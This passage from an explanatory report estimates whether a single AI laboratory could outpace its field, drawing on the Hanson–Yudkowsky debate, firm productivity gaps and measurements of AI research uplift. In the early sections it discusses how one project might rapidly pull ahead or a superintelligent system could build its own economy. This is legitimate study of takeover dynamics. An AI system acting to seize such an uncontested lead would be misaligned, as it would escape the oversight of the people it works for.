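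Hanson also doesn't see how k could become very large. In his view, intelligence is an ability to do many mental tasks by combining many well-made parts, or modules. A system that innovates much better across a wide range of tasks would need much better versions of perhaps thousands of modules, which he thinks would take more innovation than one project can produce. He adds that in nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference.

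The language models of the 2020s have weakened this part of Hanson's argument, because a single training method improves their performance on many tasks at once. The companies that build them are also far larger, relative to their field, than the projects he had in mind. A project that does a fifth of all AI research needs a k of only 4 to out-produce everyone else in the field. Such a project would still be a small part of the world economy, so his objection to a sudden takeover of everything is stronger than his objection to one company dominating AI research.

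Christiano describes how a lead of the narrower kind could become one of the wider kind. If the world suddenly realised that AI research was worth more than almost everything else, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. Its k need not change, because s would jump when the world revalued the company's existing work. Christiano did not think this very likely, and expected clearer communication to make it less likely.

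Grace doesn't fully accept either Hanson's conclusion or Bostrom's. She agrees that human-level AI would attract more effort, but points out that this is very different from one project rivalling the world in producing useful inputs, which she calls "an ambitious goal". She also notes that before the crossover, most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests to her that the rest of the world is improving about as fast during that period. If so, the assumption that everyone else stays as they were is false during the period when the project most depends on it.

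### Yudkowsky's case for better minds

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that an AI project would not have to compete with the full effort of seven billion human brains. Most people are not scientists, and most scientists work on other problems. Those who work on the relevant problem need sleep, spend years learning what others already know, and can share their thoughts only through low-bandwidth means such as speech. Yudkowsky therefore suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to compete.

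His deductions raise s in the formula. A project may have a minute share of the world's thinking and still have a large share of the thinking about its particular problem. But any estimate of s that starts with AI researchers and their chips already includes most of these deductions, so making them again would count them twice. The main deduction left to make is for how inefficiently researchers work together.

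Yudkowsky writes that "human science scales ludicrously poorly with increased numbers of scientists", and that an extra decade seems far more valuable than extra people. One of his examples is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played a team of over 50,000 people who chose their moves by majority vote over the internet. The team played much better than its best individual members could have, but it lost after 62 moves. Yudkowsky adds in a later note that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum, which weakens the evidence substantially. He also says that the sociology of science is not his field.

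If he is right, λ is low for people, and the consequences depend on whether it is low for AI as well. Suppose that 10,000 researchers work in a field, λ is 0.5, and the rule holds all the way down to a single researcher. Together they then progress only as fast as 100 researchers who never got in each other's way. An AI system with the same problems as people would have to add the equivalent of 30,000 researchers to double the pace. A system whose copies coordinated perfectly, and whose work did not overlap with anyone else's, would have to add only 100. The contrast is surely too extreme, but it shows why people who agree that λ is low can still disagree widely about whether one system could match the rest of the field.

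Yudkowsky recognises that problems may be getting harder about as fast as fields add scientists, or that discoveries may have to come one after another. Either would explain the poor scaling, and AI copies working in parallel would then not scale much better than people do. He finds it more plausible that scientific institutions and human habits are to blame, which a single AI running on more hardware need not share. Bloom and colleagues measured a fall in research productivity, which fits the explanation that problems get harder but does not rule out bad institutions.

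Yudkowsky also expects better minds to produce a large k. Humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees, and he doubts that numbers, language and one-off thresholds that humans have already crossed entirely explain this. If modest changes in brain design could have such large effects, a better-designed AI might far outperform human researchers. AI Impacts responds that evolution was not selecting for the things humans now excel at, such as science, whereas AI developers aim at their targets directly, so their progress might be much smoother. It also thinks human success may owe more to sharing innovations within groups than to superior individual minds. Measurements of what AI systems add to research will probably do more to settle the dispute than comparisons with chimpanzees.

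Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that sharing matters. In his example, China was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia by 3 per cent, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had produced. Chimpanzees never caught up with early humans, because genetic improvements did not pass from one species to the other. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to resemble the separate species more than the trading countries, partly because their systems were so different that they could hardly exchange improvements. But chess programs had advanced faster once their developers shared code, and this moved him some way towards Hanson's view.

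He still expected a local explosion mainly because he thought large enough returns to self-improvement would outweigh everything else. A project seven days ahead of its nearest competitor might gain so much in that time that the competitor could never catch up. This requires k to grow faster than rivals can copy the advances behind it.

Hanson has since made that condition explicit. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a forum post that criticises him, quotes his statement that the project must keep others from using its key innovation while it grows. The post replies that a superintelligent system could create its own highly productive economy from scratch and would not need anyone else's. A commenter objected that a system has such powers only after it has pulled far ahead, so they cannot explain how it got there. The objection seems right. An enormous k would make b irrelevant, but that does not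 explain how one project reaches it while its competitors are watching.

### Does AI progress come in large lumps?

In a later post on Overcoming Bias (2018), Hanson reduces much of the dispute to how lumpy innovation is, meaning how much of its value comes from a few big advances rather than many small ones. He argues that one team could leap far ahead of the others only if AI progress were unusually lumpy. He says research on innovation in general clearly finds that most of the value comes from many small advances.

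Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence to the contrary. It learned the board game Go without any record of human play and still surpassed its predecessors, which suggested to him that a single advance could make a vast store of human knowledge unnecessary. Hanson replied that one large advance, like one large earthquake, should not much change anyone's estimate of how large such events usually are. He conceded that two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

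Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. Most disciplines have nearly the same distribution of citations once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. He reasoned that if machine learning were much lumpier than other fields, its citations would be more unequal too, and he predicted that they would not be. He acknowledged that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance, in which case a lumpy field and a smooth one would look the same, but he thought this unlikely. A more serious problem for AI today is that an advance a company keeps secret collects no citations, and secret advances are the ones that would give it a lead.

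In the formula, lumpiness limits how large a k one laboratory can have before others catch up. Suppose AI methods eventually make researchers 21 times as productive, in ten equal steps of about 1.36 times each. If rivals copy every step before the leader takes the next, the leader is never more than 1.36 times as productive as they are. By the end the whole field is 21 times as productive and, with λ at 1, moves 21 times as fast. If the gain instead arrives all at once, in a laboratory that has 5 per cent of the field's effort and keeps the gain secret, that laboratory is 21 times as productive as its rivals, but the field moves only twice as fast.

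Doubts about a local explosion are therefore no reason to expect a low m. Hanson himself expected rapid change to spread across the world once AI could replace nearly all human workers.

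## How much firms and research groups already differ

A laboratory with 5 per cent of its field's effort must become 3 times as productive to make the field a tenth faster, and 21 times as productive to double the field's pace. One way to judge these multiples is to compare them with the existing productivity gaps between organisations that do the same work. If the best factories in an industry produce twice as much from the same inputs as the worst, a claimed 1.5-fold gain is unremarkable, but a 21-fold gain would far exceed what managers and engineers achieve by ordinary means. Economists have measured these gaps carefully for firms, but the evidence on research groups is thinner and harder to interpret.

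### Total factor productivity

Output per worker is the easiest measure of productivity, but it flatters a factory that simply has more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) corrects for this by dividing output by all the measured inputs together. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, a review of research on individual businesses, gives the usual form:

TFP = Y / (C^a · L^b · M^c)

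Y is output, C is capital (machinery and buildings), L is labour and M is materials. The exponents are elasticities, which economists often take from each input's share of costs. Suppose they are 0.2 for capital, 0.3 for labour and 0.5 for materials, and that one plant has twice the machinery of another but the same staff and materials. If the first plant makes 30 per cent more, its output per worker is also 30 per cent higher, but its TFP is only 13 per cent higher, because the extra machinery accounts for the rest.

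The productivity multiple k is a similar ratio, but it compares one laboratory with itself, while the studies below compare different firms.

TFP is a residual, so it includes everything that raises output but hasn't been counted as an input, such as better workers, in-house software or a good location. Syverson calls it in some ways "a measure of our ignorance". Economists also usually have data on a plant's revenue rather than the quantity it makes. Efficient plants tend to charge less, so revenue understates their lead over competitors. A plant that faces little competition can charge more, which makes it look more efficient than it is.

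### Gaps between firms

Syverson found that in the average narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity made 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th. In an industry two standard deviations more unequal than average, the ratio is about 2.7. Syverson also cites Hsieh and Klenow (2009), who found ratios of over 5 in China and India. Large gaps also occur in richer countries: Fox and Smeets found an average ratio of 3.27 across eight Danish manufacturing and service industries.

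The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity* (2024) gives newer American figures for 86 manufacturing industries. It compares the 75th percentile with the 25th, a narrower span. In 2021 the average ratio was 1.7 for TFP and 2.6 for output per hour worked, up from 1.6 and 2.3 in 1987. The logarithm of TFP roughly follows a bell curve, so a ratio of 1.7 between these percentiles means about 2.7 between the 90th and the 10th. Some industries are much more uniform than others. Among makers of vehicle bodies and trailers, the 2021 ratio was 1.3. Among beverage makers it was 1.8, down from nearly 3.3 in 2000.

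Output per worker differs more than TFP in Europe too. According to the OECD's *Labour productivity patterns across firm sizes*, the most productive tenth of firms in 15 countries, nearly all European, produce about seven times as much per worker as the least productive tenth in the same country and industry. Firm size explains little of this, since about 95 per cent of the variation within an industry is between firms of similar size. The top quarter of firms with two to four workers can be more productive than the median firm with 20 to 49.

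The gap is even larger for an input that firms can more easily do without. De Lyon and Dechezleprêtre (2025), in *The great dispersion in energy productivity between firms*, found that firms at the 90th percentile produced 20 times as much per unit of energy as firms at the 10th, compared with five times as much per worker. Output per researcher could come to vary widely for the same reason. If a laboratory replaced nine tenths of its researchers with AI systems that cost as much and did the same work, its output per researcher would rise tenfold, but its output per dollar would not change.

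OECD's *The best versus the rest* compares firms at the global frontier, defined as roughly the top 5 per cent in each industry across 24 countries, with all other firms. In 2013 the frontier firms were on average three to four times as productive as the others. Pooling countries probably widens this gap, since a firm in a rich country may be ahead for reasons unrelated to how it is run.

The frontier firms' lead had also been growing. Between 2001 and 2013 their output per worker grew by 2.8 per cent a year in manufacturing, compared with 0.6 per cent for other firms, and by 3.6 per cent a year in services, compared with 0.4 per cent. Over twelve years the gap widened by about 30 per cent in manufacturing and 46 per cent in services. Higher mark-ups at the leading firms explain less than a third of the divergence in TFP. Yet overall TFP performed worse in the industries where the gap grew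 most, which suggests that the other firms were getting slower at adopting what the leaders knew. A growing lead is therefore poor evidence that a whole industry has sped up.

| Comparison | Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| US plants, 75th to 25th percentile, 2021 | TFP | 1.7 |
| US plants, 90th to 10th percentile | TFP | 1.9 |
| Danish firms, 90th to 10th percentile | TFP | 3.3 |
| Chinese and Indian firms, 90th to 10th percentile | TFP | over 5 |
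| Global top 5 per cent to all other firms | Output per worker | 3 to 4 |
| Top tenth to bottom tenth, 15 countries | Output per worker | about 7 |
| Firms in nine countries, 90th to 10th percentile | Output per unit of energy | 20 |

### Why competition does not close the gaps

Syverson describes a simple model in which inefficient firms survive alongside efficient ones. Each new firm pays a fixed sum to enter the industry, and only then learns how productive it will be. Firms below a certain level of productivity would lose money, so they leave at once. The rest stay, because even the best firm cannot serve the whole market. Its costs rise as it expands, or it has to cut its prices to attract customers who prefer something slightly different, so a firm half as productive can survive on the remaining customers.

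Real productivity gaps between plants fade, but slowly. When economists use a plant's total factor productivity in one year to predict it in the next, they get a coefficient of 0.6 to 0.8 on a logarithmic scale. With a coefficient of 0.7, a plant twice as productive as the average would typically be about 1.6 times as productive a year later and about 1.1 times after five years. The true decline is probably slower, because errors in measuring a single year's output make a plant's lead look more temporary than it is.

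Management is one cause that researchers have been able to test. Syverson describes a survey by Bloom and Van Reenen of more than 700 medium-sized firms in four countries, in which interviewers scored 18 management practices without telling the managers. Scoring at the 75th percentile rather than the 25th was associated with 3.2 to 7.5 per cent higher TFP. This is only 10 to 23 per cent of the TFP gap between firms at the 75th and 25th percentiles of TFP. The result is a correlation, and it may arise because successful firms can more easily afford good management.

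An experiment in India gives better evidence of cause and effect. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, in *Does Management Matter?*, arranged free management consulting for randomly chosen plants of large textile firms and compared them with a control group. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. The Innovation Growth Lab reports that quality defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth, and yearly profits rose by about $325,000 per firm. The consulting cost $75,000 per plant at a discounted rate. Firms seem not to have adopted the practices the consultants recommended earlier mainly because they did not know about them or did not believe they would be profitable. Badly managed firms stayed in business partly because the better ones had too few trusted managers to expand.

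*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that after nine years few of the practices had spread to competing firms, although many had spread between plants of the same firm. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices by then. One of the researchers, writing for the World Bank, put the remaining difference in management practices between treated and control plants at 19.7 percentage points.

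A 17 per cent gain is useful for judging claims about k because it is the measured effect of a deliberate change. About ten such gains, compounded, would cover a fivefold gap like the one between Indian firms at the 10th and 90th percentiles. If a laboratory with 5 per cent of its field's effort improved by 17 per cent, the field would move less than 1 per cent faster.

### Individual researchers

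Individual scientists seem to differ much more than factories do. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². Under this rule, about 61 per cent of authors have one paper, 15 per cent have two and 7 per cent have three. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, the 6 per cent of authors with ten or more produce about 45 per cent of the total.

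Lotka's count exaggerates the differences in ability, because it includes people who published once and then left science. It also credits joint papers only to the senior author. In 1957 William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, partly avoided the first problem by comparing people employed at the same research laboratories. He found that some published at least fifty times as fast as others. The logarithm of the publication rate roughly followed a bell curve, as one would expect if output were the product of many separate factors.

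Shockley suggested eight: finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write it up, writing well, learning from criticism, submitting the paper to a journal, and making the changes that the journal asks for. If F₁ to F₈ are a researcher's abilities at these stages, output is:

P = F₁ × F₂ × F₃ × … × F₈

If a researcher's output is the product of abilities at eight stages, someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at every stage produces about 26 times as much (1.5^8), even though no single difference between the two is remarkable. A shortfall at one stage also matters more than it would if the abilities were added together, since someone who never submits a paper publishes nothing, however good the other seven abilities are.

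However, few people are 50 per cent better at everything. Suppose that the eight abilities vary independently and that a researcher at the 90th percentile of each is 1.5 times as good as the median. The researcher at the 90th percentile of total output is then only about 3 times as productive as the median, and 10 times as productive as the one at the 10th percentile. The 26-fold difference requires someone to be in the top tenth for all eight abilities, which would happen once in a hundred million people. If people who are good at one stage tend to be good at the others, the spread is wider and such people are less rare.

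The multiplication also makes sense only if the stages are hurdles that each idea must clear. If one researcher's ideas clear each of eight hurdles 40 per cent of the time and another's clear them 60 per cent of the time, the second has about 26 times as many successes. But if a researcher's ideas already clear each hurdle 90 per cent of the time, never failing would make that researcher only 2.3 times as productive. If the stages are instead tasks that take time, someone who does all eight 50 per cent faster finishes only 50 per cent more papers.

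Under the multiplicative model, an AI system would increase output most by helping at stages where researchers now fail often. A system that made ideas 1.5 times as likely to survive each of three of the eight stages would multiply output by 3.4. A system that only saved time on those stages would do much less, because the other five would take as long as before.

Programmers are another popular example of large differences. In a 1960s experiment by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, twelve experienced programmers worked on the same tasks. On one task, the slowest took 28 times as long as the fastest to find the errors. Critics objected that the programmers had used different languages and kinds of computer access. Steve McConnell, who writes about software development, replied that a gap of more than tenfold remains after correcting for this. But any comparison of the fastest with the slowest exaggerates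 ordinary differences. If programmers at the 90th percentile were 4 times as fast as those at the 10th, the fastest in a group of twelve would typically be about 6 times as fast as the slowest.

### Research organisations

A system that raises the output of a whole laboratory should be compared with differences between laboratories, which are smaller than differences between individual researchers. A laboratory's output averages the work of many people, so its best researcher puts it less far ahead of its competitors than that researcher is ahead of a typical colleague.

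The drug industry allows a rough comparison of firms, because regulators decide what counts as a new drug. In 2012 Forbes magazine divided the research spending of a dozen large companies over fifteen years by the number of their drugs that regulators had approved. The cost per drug ran from about $3.7 billion at Amgen to $11.8 billion at AstraZeneca, a ratio of 3.2. Chance could explain much of this difference. If twelve equally good companies each expected ten approvals, the luckiest would typically get about fifteen and the unluckiest about five. The comparison also gives minor and major drugs equal weight, and the spending includes research on drugs that regulators had yet to approve.

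Studies of grants suggest that bigger research groups are not more productive per dollar. In 2013, Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie compared the funding of Canadian university researchers in three disciplines with their publications and citations. Researchers with larger grants had more impact in total but less per dollar, so which groups rank highest depends on which measure is used.

The leading AI laboratories are harder to compare because they publish little about their findings and staff. Under simple assumptions, though, their computing power limits how far apart their productivity could be. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much computing power as Anthropic and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI. If all three had produced equally valuable research and used the same fraction of their computing power for it, SpaceXAI would have been 2.8 times as productive as OpenAI per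 unit of computing power. A larger advantage would require SpaceXAI to have produced more valuable research than OpenAI. Even if the laboratories' models were equally good, their research might not be, since a laboratory can catch up by copying published methods.

### What inflates the gaps, and what hides them

Luck matters more for research than for factories, because a factory makes thousands of units and a researcher may have only a few successes in a decade. If equally able scientists each expect to publish five papers in a given period, chance alone will leave the one at the 90th percentile with eight and the one at the 10th with two, a ratio of 4. Averaging over several years reduces the problem. The OECD found that the gap between frontier firms and the rest kept widening even when it used three-year averages, so a few lucky years cannot explain the trend.

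Credit also complicates the comparison. If a professor's name goes on every paper from a group of ten, and each member produces two papers a year, the professor appears ten times as productive as the others. Dividing the papers by the number of people removes the difference, but it also removes any credit for choosing good problems and hiring good people. Resources have a similar effect. A scientist with a better microscope publishes more, so the microscope should be counted as an input. Citations distort the comparison further because researchers tend to cite people who are already well known.

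Other factors make gaps look smaller than they are. Laboratories do not hire people they expect to produce nothing, and unprofitable firms close, so surveys miss the bottom of the range. Paper counts also give minor and major results the same weight. If the best researchers write more and better papers, the count understates their lead.

Shockley found that a researcher had to produce 30 to 50 per cent more to earn a 10 per cent higher salary. If this relationship holds across the whole range, someone who produces ten times as much earns only 1.7 to 2.3 times as much, and so costs far less per paper. Firms may have to share more of the gain from higher productivity with their workers. OECD found that average wages were $20,000 to $26,000 a year higher at frontier firms than at other firms, so frontier firms' advantage is smaller per dollar of wages than per worker.

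The same distinction applies to the cost of the AI system. Suppose a laboratory doubles its output with a system that raises its budget by half. Its k is 2, but its output per dollar has risen by only a third. k is the right number for estimating the field's pace, as long as the money would not otherwise have gone into research. If the laboratory had to cut its own staff or experiments to pay for the system, k has to account for the output lost to those cuts.

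### Which multiples are plausible

The smaller thresholds lie well within the range of existing gaps. If λ is 1, a laboratory with a fifth of its field's effort needs a k of 1.5 to make the field 10 per cent faster. OpenAI, with an estimated 17 per cent of all AI research, would need about 1.6. Plants in the same narrow industry often differ by more than this.

The laboratory with a 5 per cent share needs a k of 3, which is near the upper end of the range and about the ratio of TFP between Danish firms at the 90th and 10th percentiles. But few laboratories that build leading AI systems are likely to start at the 10th percentile. If productivity is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, moving from the median to the 90th percentile multiplies productivity by only the square root of the full ratio. That is 1.4 for the average US manufacturing industry, 1.8 for Denmark and about 2.2 where the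 full ratio is 5. A laboratory that is already the best in its field gains nothing by catching up with others.

Doubling the pace of a field takes a much larger k. OpenAI would need a k of about 7, which matches the gap in output per worker between the top and bottom tenths of European firms, and part of that gap comes from machinery. A k of 7 exceeds every TFP ratio in the table except perhaps those for China and India. A k of 21 is far above the recorded TFP ratios. Ratios that large appear only in energy use and between individuals at the extremes, and neither is a difference in what a whole organisation gets from all its inputs. A λ below 1 would raise both required values of k.

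The threshold is lower for a laboratory that is already unusually productive. Suppose it has 5 per cent of the field's inputs but gets twice as much from them as everyone else. Its real share of the field's effort is then 0.10 out of 1.05, or 9.5 per cent, and the k it needs to double the field's pace falls from 21 to 11.5. Estimates of s based on computing power or spending leave out these differences in productivity, so they set the threshold too high for the most productive laboratories and too low for the least productive.

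None of these ratios is an upper limit for AI. The firms differ this much even though their people have similar abilities and tools, and no firm can copy its best employee. Suppose one researcher in a laboratory of 100 is ten times as productive as each of the others. The laboratory produces 109 units of research, of which she contributes 10. If copies of her filled all 100 posts, it would produce 1,000 units, so k would be 9.2 without any researcher being better than she already is. Copies would probably have many of the same ideas, which would reduce the gain, and copies of an AI system need chips that could otherwise run experiments. But a system as good as the best human researchers could also work faster than they do, so k could exceed the largest gap between people.

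The record of firms is therefore more useful for judging today's AI systems than for ruling out large gains from later ones. While people choose the problems and check the results, a system is a tool inside an ordinary organisation, and a claim that it makes a whole laboratory five times as productive should need much stronger evidence than a claim of a 20 per cent gain. The comparison with firms becomes less useful as copies of the system take over whole research projects, because differences between human organisations are weak evidence about a workforce that a laboratory can enlarge by buying chips.

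## Measuring what the system adds to its users' research

Some measures of how much an AI system helps a laboratory are closer to finished research than others. Benchmarks are the furthest away because they test the system on its own. Researchers' estimates of their own gains come next, followed by counts of the code they write, randomised trials that time their work, and the research they complete. Measured gains tend to be smaller the closer the measure is to finished research.

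### Speed and value

Suppose a researcher without AI completes five analyses a week, one per day. With AI, each analysis takes half a day, and she spends the time she saves building ten small dashboards, at a quarter of a day each. Each dashboard would have taken two days without AI, so she would never have built any. The week's work would have taken 25 days without AI, which makes her look five times as fast, although she is only twice as fast on her original tasks.

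If five more analyses would have been worth as much as the first five, and she still preferred the dashboards, her useful output has risen by a factor of 2 to 5. If she had run out of things to analyse and the dashboards are nearly worthless, the factor could be little more than 1.

The gain that matters for the field is the gain in the value of research. This gain, U, is the value of the research a person does with the system divided by the value of the research they would do without it. U covers only labour, unlike the productivity multiple k, which covers all of a laboratory's inputs.

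### Benchmarks

A benchmark sets an AI system fixed tasks and scores the results, usually automatically. In one benchmark, Anthropic gives each new version of its AI model, Claude, code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so the result for Mythos Preview doesn't mean that real training runs have become 52 times faster.

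The main bias is in the choice of tasks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering rather than coming up with research ideas and choosing between them. Anthropic has tried to test this kind of research judgement. It asked various models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A system with this record could help a stuck researcher without being ready to take over the choice of direction.

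### Researchers' own estimates

Researchers can ask users directly how much a system adds to their work, though users may not know. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks) includes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The question was about projects that respondents would have worked on anyway, but some may have counted tasks they do only because they have AI.

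The largest detailed survey is by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work. For example, it asked how long they would have taken to produce work of the same value without AI, and how many copies of them without AI their employer would need to replace them. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. When METR asked about speed instead, the median was 3x.

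Respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. The median respondent would have given up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the value of their employees' extra output.

The sample is probably biased towards people with strong views about AI, since only about 2 per cent of those METR emailed responded. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about METR's earlier finding that people overestimate such gains. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could examine public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

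Smaller surveys are even less informative. Anthropic's surveys for two earlier models had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

### Counting code

The amount of code produced is easier to measure than its value. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged (added to its shared codebase) in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

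AI could write a large share of the code without speeding up research. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of the code but the total amount stayed the same, engineers would type less, and any benefit would depend on what they did with the time saved. The total amount of code is a more useful measure, but estimating research gains from it requires a model of how researchers use code.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts with the simplest one. Let M be the factor by which code output has risen, and c the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If 1 per cent more code adds c per cent to research output, and all other work stays the same:

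U = M^c

With M at 8, c at 0.5, and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between code and other work, U is 2.83. Changing σ makes little difference here.

| σ between code and other work | Implied speed-up of coding | Share of time now spent coding | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time away from coding once it becomes easy. An eightfold rise in code then implies coding has sped up much more than eightfold, which leaves far more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers shift their time towards coding, so coding must have sped up less than eightfold. These effects nearly cancel when M is close to 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happens to be near that.

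The result is much more sensitive to c. U is 1.9 when c is 0.3 and 4.3 when c is 0.7. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable.

Lines of code may overstate the rise in output, because AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial, ten developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (95 per cent confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold rise at Anthropic by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise. Kwa also corrects for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. Together, the two corrections lower U to between 1.84 and 2.08. But he doubts that longer code explains most of the rise at Anthropic, because output there went from 2.5 to 8 times its old level within two quarters, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

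Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that displays the dependencies between a project's tasks, and completely reworking a project's statistics for a single sanity check. His central estimate for Anthropic is about 2.5 from coding alone, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Other researchers estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times for seven of METR's technical staff on tasks they did with a coding agent. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public repository for Codex, its coding agent, would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimate exceeded 24 hours on 8 per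 cent of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. METR and Epoch AI treat such estimates as upper limits, because without AI people would have built less, or built things differently.

### Work that AI leads

Companies have also begun to measure how much research work they hand over to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how far AI had automated the company's R&D. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was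 at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for this and that using AI to rate AI's work is also risky.

Even an accurate share would not be enough to calculate U. Suppose that 26 per cent of researchers' old work now takes them no time, and the other 74 per cent takes as long as before. They can do 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much. If AI also makes them 1.5 times as fast at the other 74 per cent, they can do about twice as much. But the index describes the work that Anthropic does now, which may include many tasks that people took on only because Claude could do them. Those tasks raise the share without saving time on the old work.

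OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the use of agents more directly. In mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a researcher's, total labour would have been 4.1 times human labour alone, but the figures don't measure what an agent's hour is worth. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what researchers used agents for.

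The number of experiments per active experimenter was also at its highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power had grown substantially over the same period, so AI agents may not account for most of the increase. OpenAI does not expect the overall pace of research to rise as fast as these measures.

Outsiders have trouble checking such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up its competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so access alone would not have settled the question.

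### Randomised trials

A randomised trial assigns tasks by chance to be done with or without AI, then compares the two groups. METR's best-known trial, which ran from February to June 2025, is now mainly of historical interest. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), although the developers believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

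METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools. The original developers now took 18 per cent less time with AI, meaning they worked 1.2 times as fast. The new recruits took 4 per cent less time. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

METR considers these results unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Participants who ran several agents at once also found it hard to record how long they spent on each task.

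A study can miss a large gain if developers don't submit all their tasks. Suppose AI saves 18 per cent of the time on the tasks they submit, but they hold back tasks that used to take 30 per cent of their working time, and AI makes them five times as fast on those. They would then be about 1.6 times as fast overall, rather than the 1.2 times measured on the submitted tasks alone.

The trials also measured time rather than value, and their participants were software developers, not AI researchers. Still, the first trial is a strong reason to discount self-reports, because it compared the same people's beliefs with their results.

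### Finished software and research

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gains further towards finished products and found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent. Releases vary in how much new work they contain, so counting them may miss some of the gain, but the difference is too large to assume that output grows in proportion to code. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported large gains among materials scientists, but it should not be used because MIT, where its author was a student, said it had no confidence in the data.

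The best evidence on research so far comes from a few individual projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Anthropic describes a more successful case, in which agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the lowest and highest scores they expected in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent of it in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

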